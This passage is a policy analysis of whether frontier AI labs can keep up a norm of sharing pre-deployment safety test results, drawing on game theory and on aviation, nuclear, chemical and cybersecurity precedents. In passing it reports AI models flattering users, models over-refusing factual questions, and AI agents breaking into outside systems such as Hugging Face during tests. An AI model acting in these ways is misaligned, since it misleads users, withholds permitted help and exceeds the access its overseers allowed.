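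In their model, a company that learns from another's security work can spend less on its own. Suppose two banks each want the protection that 10 units of spending would buy, and when one bank shares what it learned, half of its spending also protects the other. If both share, each needs to spend only 6.7 units, because the other's spending provides the remaining 3.3 units of protection.

| What the two banks do | This bank spends | The other bank spends |
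|---|---:|---:|
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 |
| Both share | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| This bank withholds, the other shares | 5 | 10 |
| This bank shares, the other withholds | 10 | 5 |

Both banks do better if they both share, but each does best by withholding while the other shares. This is true even though sharing costs nothing in the example and the banks do not compete. When one bank shares, the other can spend less and then has less information to share in return. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn conclude that companies will try to free-ride unless something gives them a reason not to.

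Labs could face the same problem with pre-deployment tests. A lab that expects to see a rival's results may run fewer tests of its own. This would save work where the two labs' models behave alike, but it would be dangerous where they differ, because the rival's tests cannot reveal a flaw that only the lab's own model has.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, better security can attract customers, and sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable when companies' products are close substitutes, so fierce competition can strengthen the case for it. But a lab's test results may reveal a lot about its next product, while news of a break-in usually reveals little about a company's.

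Nobody may know that a company has withheld information about a break-in, because the company itself may not have noticed it. Contributions can also fall quickly. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through one federal programme fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing. Companies that stayed in the programme could still receive whatever the others sent, so they had little reason to make up the loss.

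### Aviation: a regulator that promises not to punish

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Sharing the warning would have taken United almost no effort and could have helped TWA avoid the crash.

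The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by asking pilots to report their mistakes. Many were reluctant, since the FAA could also punish them. In 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. NASA removes the names from the reports and publishes the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the fine or suspension, provided there was no accident or crime and the pilot has not broken the rules in the previous five years.

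This approach makes reporting safer instead of penalising silence. It lowers the equivalent of c, a lab's loss from sharing. In Young's evolutionary model, lowering c helps a norm survive more than raising the value of the information by the same amount. Because the reports come from individual pilots, controllers and mechanics, an airline's managers also cannot easily keep a problem quiet.

But the system still needs an enforcer, because a pilot values protection from the FAA only if the FAA could otherwise impose a penalty. If no regulator would punish a lab for a bad test result, immunity from regulators would give the lab no reason to share it. Protection from antitrust or other lawsuits might still help.

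### How the labs compare

The Frontier Model Forum mentions aviation and nuclear energy as industries AI can learn from, and another proposal is to copy the US financial industry's self-regulatory body. The table compares conditions in each industry discussed here with those facing frontier labs.

| Industry | Who could detect withholding or shirking? | What did a defector gain? | Did one failure hurt others? | Was there an enforcer? |
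|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, before certification | Few people, since firms graded themselves | Savings on pollution control | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Not for the code, though pollution laws applied |
| Nuclear power | Visiting engineers, INPO and the NRC | Fewer repairs, less embarrassment | Yes | INPO, insurers and the NRC |
| Cybersecurity | Often nobody | Lower spending, no bad publicity | Sometimes, if attackers reused a method | Usually not for voluntary sharing |
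| Aviation | Colleagues, controllers and flight recorders | Avoiding blame | Yes | The FAA |
| Frontier labs | Rivals, but late and only in part | Possibly a valuable lead | Probably | None, in the case considered here |

The labs are most like nuclear operators in that there are few of them, they deal with each other repeatedly, and a disaster at one would probably cause trouble for all. But the nuclear operators had weak competition, strong inspection and a regulator, and the labs in this case have none of these. The labs' ability to detect withholding is closer to that of companies sharing cybersecurity information, and the labs may have much more to gain by withholding.

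Labs could try to copy INPO's visits, but an engineer from a rival lab would see an unreleased model and might learn how to build something similar. A nuclear plant sells the same electricity as its neighbour, so its operator risks much less by letting a visitor in. Outside evaluators could avoid this problem if the labs gave them enough access and let them report their findings to the other labs.

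An insurer might supply some of the missing pressure. Trout argues for a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the leading developers together, to cover them against catastrophes. It would have a reason to inspect each developer and could charge careless ones more. But he does not expect one to form unless governments require developers to buy this cover.

The comparison with Responsible Care is limited because the program was mainly a promise to behave better, and the studies measured pollution and accidents, not whether companies told each other the truth. Its poor results show how easily firms can adopt a code only on paper, but they aren't direct evidence about an exchange in which a company that sends nothing receives nothing. The steel minimills described earlier are closer to that kind of exchange.

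These well-known cases may also be unrepresentative. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in American trade associations, found that the codes had emerged only in industries that the public or government distrusted or considered unsafe. The chemical, nuclear and aviation programmes each followed a disaster that showed companies how a failure elsewhere could hurt them. AI labs might find it harder to agree on a sharing norm before a comparable disaster. Researchers have also had much less reason to study industries in which a few companies tried sharing safety information and quietly stopped.

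## What AI developers have done, and whether it amounts to a norm

Frontier labs exchange some safety information. Their main standing arrangement is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Forum, describes the agreement as voluntary and as enabling members to share, so a member that shares nothing doesn't seem to break it.

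### What the Forum's members share

*FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information the agreement covers. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

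Pre-deployment test results could easily fit these categories. OpenAI found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws on its own, which is a capability of concern, and a poor safeguard score would reveal a vulnerability.

In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum set out the only nine ways members may use the information they receive. All nine must serve safety or security, and they include designing evaluations, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The restriction should reduce what a lab loses by sharing, because a rival that reads about a dangerous new model isn't supposed to use the information to plan its own launch. But the rival's executives can't forget what they have read, and it would be hard to prove that they had changed a launch date because of a shared file.

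The Forum reports that its members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this has led to concrete improvements at member companies. Its two 2026 updates give no figures. They also don't show how much each company shared, whether any of it arrived before the relevant model went on sale, or whether any company shared a result that embarrassed it.

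The updates also leave out whether a member that contributes nothing still receives what the others send. Under the payoffs used earlier, the agreement is a prisoner's dilemma if it does, and a swap in which sharing can be an equilibrium if it doesn't.

Jailbreaks are probably the easiest material for developers to start sharing. One that works on a company's model often works on a competitor's too, so the information is valuable to both. Sharing it also reveals little about what the sender will release next, whereas a capability score from an unfinished model could reveal a lot. Similarly, the steel engineers von Hippel interviewed traded know-how freely but withheld anything vital to their own company.

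The Forum plans a pilot with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. xAI and the leading Chinese labs are outside the agreement, so members can't punish them by cutting them off.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

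Each company found some faults in the other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, and that almost every model from both companies sometimes told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer useful ones.

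This arrangement deals with the hardest problem in the swap, because a lab can't leave out its worst scores when its rival runs the tests and writes up the results. The exchange was also clearly reciprocal, since each company gave the other access.

However, every model in the exercise was already on sale. Either company could have bought access and run most of the tests without asking, so neither revealed secrets about an upcoming product. By the time they published, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1, neither of which the exercise covered. The exercise shows that two close rivals will accept criticism from each other, but not that they would exchange results when a warning could still change a release.

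At about the same time, in early August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. So labs do retaliate against each other, but Anthropic deliberately exempted safety work. That was probably good for safety, but it also suggests that a lab might be reluctant to punish another by withholding safety information. On the broad reading of Young, the threat of that punishment is what sustains the norm.

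### Promises from 2023 and 2024

The labs had promised to share information well before the Forum's agreement. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to test models inside and outside the company before release, and to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

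Four of the original seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum within a week. The Forum's members signed the sharing agreement 20 months later. Little seemed to happen in between, perhaps partly because a promise to "work towards" sharing has no deadline.

Wang, Huang and colleagues later assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study relied on public information, so a company that protected its weights well but never disclosed this would still have scored badly.

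At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a safety framework setting out which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do about them. Most of the leading labs eventually did so. This is a better record than one might expect from a pledge without penalties, but a framework is much easier to produce than an unflattering test result, because the company writes it, chooses the thresholds and can revise them later.

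Outside groups have tried to add pressure by grading the labs. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and both xAI and Meta a D. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores how much developers disclose about their models, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The questions and the group of companies changed between the two years, so only part of the fall may be due to companies disclosing less. If customers cared a great deal about these grades, a company with a D would probably try hard to raise it.

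### Missing and late system cards

A lab's behaviour is easiest to observe when it fails to publish a system card, because everyone can see that the card is missing. Three companies did this within about four months in 2025.

| Model | Released | What happened to the card |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Google published it about three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | OpenAI published none |
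| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | xAI published it about six weeks later |

Google said its first release had been experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so didn't need a card. Both explanations depend on how a promise was worded, much as a lab might reinterpret an agreement to share "adequate detail".

Rivals responded most openly to Grok 4. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing card "reckless". Marks conceded that Anthropic and other companies had faults, but said they at least did some testing before release and wrote it up. Both men wrote on social media, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced that it would treat xAI differently.

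This is social pressure of the sort Young describes. Researchers at competing labs shared an idea of what a developer ought to publish and were angry when one didn't. But they could do little more than disapprove. xAI wasn't receiving the Forum's private information, so the other labs couldn't take it away, and they could hardly stop xAI from reading their system cards.

It is hard to tell whether the criticism led xAI to publish its card on August 20. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models had begun to apply to new models on August 2, and xAI had just signed the safety chapter of the code that explains how to comply. It would have had to start writing such documents anyway.

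The lapses also didn't spread as the tipping model might suggest. If Anthropic had been publishing system cards mainly because Google, OpenAI and xAI did, it had good reason to reconsider by mid-July. But it kept publishing long ones, and so did OpenAI for the models it considered most advanced. This fits a self-enforcing norm only if the labs saw the lapses as isolated mistakes. The other explanation is that each lab has its own reasons to publish and doesn't much mind what the others do.

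### Rules that loosen if a rival breaks them

The labs' safety policies give more direct evidence about whether one lab's behaviour depends on another's. Several let the company lower its standards if a competitor already has.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also have to stay more protective than the other developer. If every lab kept to that last condition, one relaxation couldn't lead to repeated rounds of weakening, because no lab could use a stricter rival as an excuse to weaken its own safeguards.

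Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025. It recommended the framework's measures to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. It reasoned that one company's precautions do little for society if another releases an equally dangerous model without them.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without adequate ones. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral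 commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

These clauses are good evidence for Young's fourth condition, that behaviour would change if expectations did, because companies would not need them for a practice they followed whatever they expected others to do. The evidence is also unusual, since the companies wrote down what they would do in a situation that might never arise.

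But the clauses concern safeguards, and none of the three mentions withholding test results. OpenAI's clause adds to disclosure by requiring the company to announce that it is relaxing a rule. A lab could lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival and still publish all its test results.

The clauses are also not a form of punishment. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards because xAI has weakened its own, xAI loses very little and may even be relieved that it no longer stands out. The threat in a grim trigger works because the cheater loses something it wants. Here the public would lose the most, so the clauses describe how a norm could break down but do little to prevent it.

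### Laws and government tests

A law might explain why the labs share test results just as well as a norm could. This report considers the case with no third-party enforcer, but the labs now face at least two such enforcers for published results.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks, what they found and how far they involved outside evaluators. They must report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the act. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

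The European code of practice, published in July 2025, calls for developers to send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their riskiest models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for breaking the underlying law.

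In the illustration based on Gan's model, a three-day lead was worth $250 million, which is 250 times the maximum Californian penalty for one violation. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion $1.5 billion, about the value of an 18-day lead. If labs obey the Californian law, they must be worried about more than the fine, perhaps including the lawsuits and bad publicity that would come with it.

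California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This partly meets the disclosure argument's condition that sellers do not lie. A lab can still choose what to emphasise, and can redact trade secrets.

Neither law can explain how system cards began, since OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, but both may well explain why the practice has continued. From 2026, a lab that publishes its results might be following a custom, obeying the law or reassuring customers, and its system card would look much the same in each case.

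Government testers receive some results much earlier. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that the center still evaluates some companies' models. The American institute and its British counterpart tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and published their findings about four weeks after the release. Rivals could read the findings once they were published, but only the governments and Anthropic had them before then.

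None of these rules requires a lab to send anything to a competitor, and they may discourage it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, companies will rationally limit what they share. A lab that would otherwise tell rivals about a near miss might stay silent if the message could be used as evidence against it.

Lawsuits may add to this worry. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the company now faces a class action over the breach. It also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, and that its executives had called for faster model testing. A private file describing those concerns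 would have been very useful to Anthropic and Google, but also to the people suing OpenAI.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. By September, OpenAI had confirmed it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three had begun talking before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

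Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They aim to launch the body at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

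On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

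The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This is the closest the four-layer plan comes to the norm of sharing pre-deployment test results. An auditor's findings go to the audited company's board, and the published commitments don't include sending them to the other signatories.

Trump nevertheless told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also called the accord morally binding. His description is close to the broad reading of Young. But Google can't police Anthropic if only Anthropic's directors see the auditor's findings.

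The accord created no new legal requirements, though its signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes the commitments as voluntary. The government may still take a larger role. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump was planning a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. A few days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If either body gained the power to penalise companies, the accord would have an enforcer.

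The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts would at least reach other companies, but usually after something had gone wrong, whereas pre-deployment results could help prevent it.

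As of early December, the accord and the Paris Call are promises with no announced penalties, and the Standards Authority is a plan whose target date has not passed. Each arrangement also involves a different set of companies.

| Company | Forum agreement | Planning the Standards Authority | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
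| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are in all four. Meta's absence from the Standards Authority is probably deliberate. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. If two or three labs need to build up a record before others join, as the coordination experiments suggest, Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious ones to start.

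### Does any of this meet Young's conditions?

The answer depends on which practice one has in mind, because different people receive the results and the penalties differ.

| Practice | Who receives the results | Before release? | Who outside the exchange could penalise a lab for stopping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | Everyone | Usually on release or later | California and the EU, for some of the contents |
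| US government testing agreements | A government agency | Often | Nobody, while testing is voluntary |
| Forum agreement | Other members | Not disclosed | Nobody, as far as the Forum has disclosed |
| 2025 cross-evaluation | One rival, then everyone | No | Nobody |

Publishing system cards comes closest to an established norm. The leading labs do it, they expect it of each other, and their researchers complain when a company doesn't. Companies could clearly also settle into another equilibrium, or at least another stable state, in which they publish only a blog post with impressive benchmark scores. The fourth condition is doubtful because nobody has seen what Anthropic would do if OpenAI and Google stopped publishing for good, and the law would now complicate that test.

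Sharing through the Forum also meets the first condition, because the labs went without a standing agreement until 2025. It probably meets the second for jailbreaks and outside threats, since each company gains from the others' warnings and reveals little in return. All six members have signed the same document, which helps create shared expectations. But the agreement merely enables sharing and gives them no common idea of how much is enough, so they may expect quite different amounts from each other.

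The practice at issue is the private exchange of unflattering results before release. There is no public evidence that the labs do this regularly, but they may do it without announcing it. The Forum's channel is confidential, and a company would have little reason to tell the public that it had warned a competitor about its own unreleased model. OpenAI may have sent such a warning about Astra through the Forum.

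In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed bad news about tests in which their models had reached systems outside the test environment. Mascellino counts four such cases at Anthropic alone. One company's disclosure might have made it easier for the next to come forward, which would look like a norm forming. But the incidents affected other people's computers, so the victims might have made them public if the companies had not. California's rules on reporting incidents also applied to all three companies. As with contraception in Bangladesh, the companies' similar behavior could have several causes.

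The conditional clauses are the best sign that the labs watch each other, but they are discouraging. The labs have said publicly that they may relax if a rival does, and they haven't promised to share more if a rival shares more. A lab that wanted to start a sharing norm could make such a promise. For example, it could offer to send its full pre-deployment results to any competitor that did the same for its own next model. Rivals would then know what they had to do in return.

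### Why do the labs want auditors?

OpenAI's representatives have argued that the industry needs independent auditors if the government won't regulate it, ABC News reported. Asking for outside checks seems odd if the labs believe that a norm of honest testing would enforce itself. They may doubt that voluntary norms will hold, or they may be willing to follow a common standard but need somebody to write it.

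On the second explanation, the auditor is like a committee that decides which side of the road people drive on. Labs already run similar tests in slightly different ways, so customers can't compare the results. Agreeing on a shared format is close to pure coordination. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules. Companies in that position need a focal point.

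The objections to the standards body also fit this explanation, because people can want a common standard and still disagree about which one it should be. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel", but he agreed that AI needs guardrails. His complaint was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect.

But a shared format requires much less than the labs have asked for. They initially wanted federal oversight, and modelled their plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms. FINRA can fine or expel its members, brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its work. Labs could agree on a benchmark without a body that has those powers. Hassabis also proposed substantial funds and computing power for testing models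 independently, which would make little sense if the testers could trust what each lab reported.

So the evidence favours the first explanation, at least for the parts of a norm where a lab has something to hide. But the labs' preference for government regulation isn't conclusive, because regulation would also have provided a common standard. They may have continued without it because they value a common standard even without penalties, or just because it was the best option available.

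Anthropic and OpenAI may also have asked for auditors out of self-interest. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and experts told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. A company might want an auditor's approval for the same reason that chemical firms wanted to belong to Responsible Care. They may also care about safety, but these motives make a lab's request for auditors weak evidence of what it would do if an audit went badly.

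An auditor could also support the norm that Young describes, rather than replace it, by making peer responses more effective. In the earlier repeated game with a private gain of 8, an auditor that raised the chance of catching a withholding lab from 10% to 50% per round would lower the discount factor needed to sustain sharing from about 0.97 to 0.86. The other labs could punish the withholding lab themselves by ceasing to share, so the auditor wouldn't have to.

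For this to work, the other labs have to find out what the auditor found. Under the White House accord they don't, because the auditor reports to the board of the company it audited. The Standards Authority could fix this fairly easily by certifying only auditors who tell every member whether a lab's shared results were complete. The auditor could do this without disclosing the results themselves, so it would reveal very little about an unreleased model. A lab that shared incomplete results would then have to explain why to the rivals whose results it hoped to receive next time.
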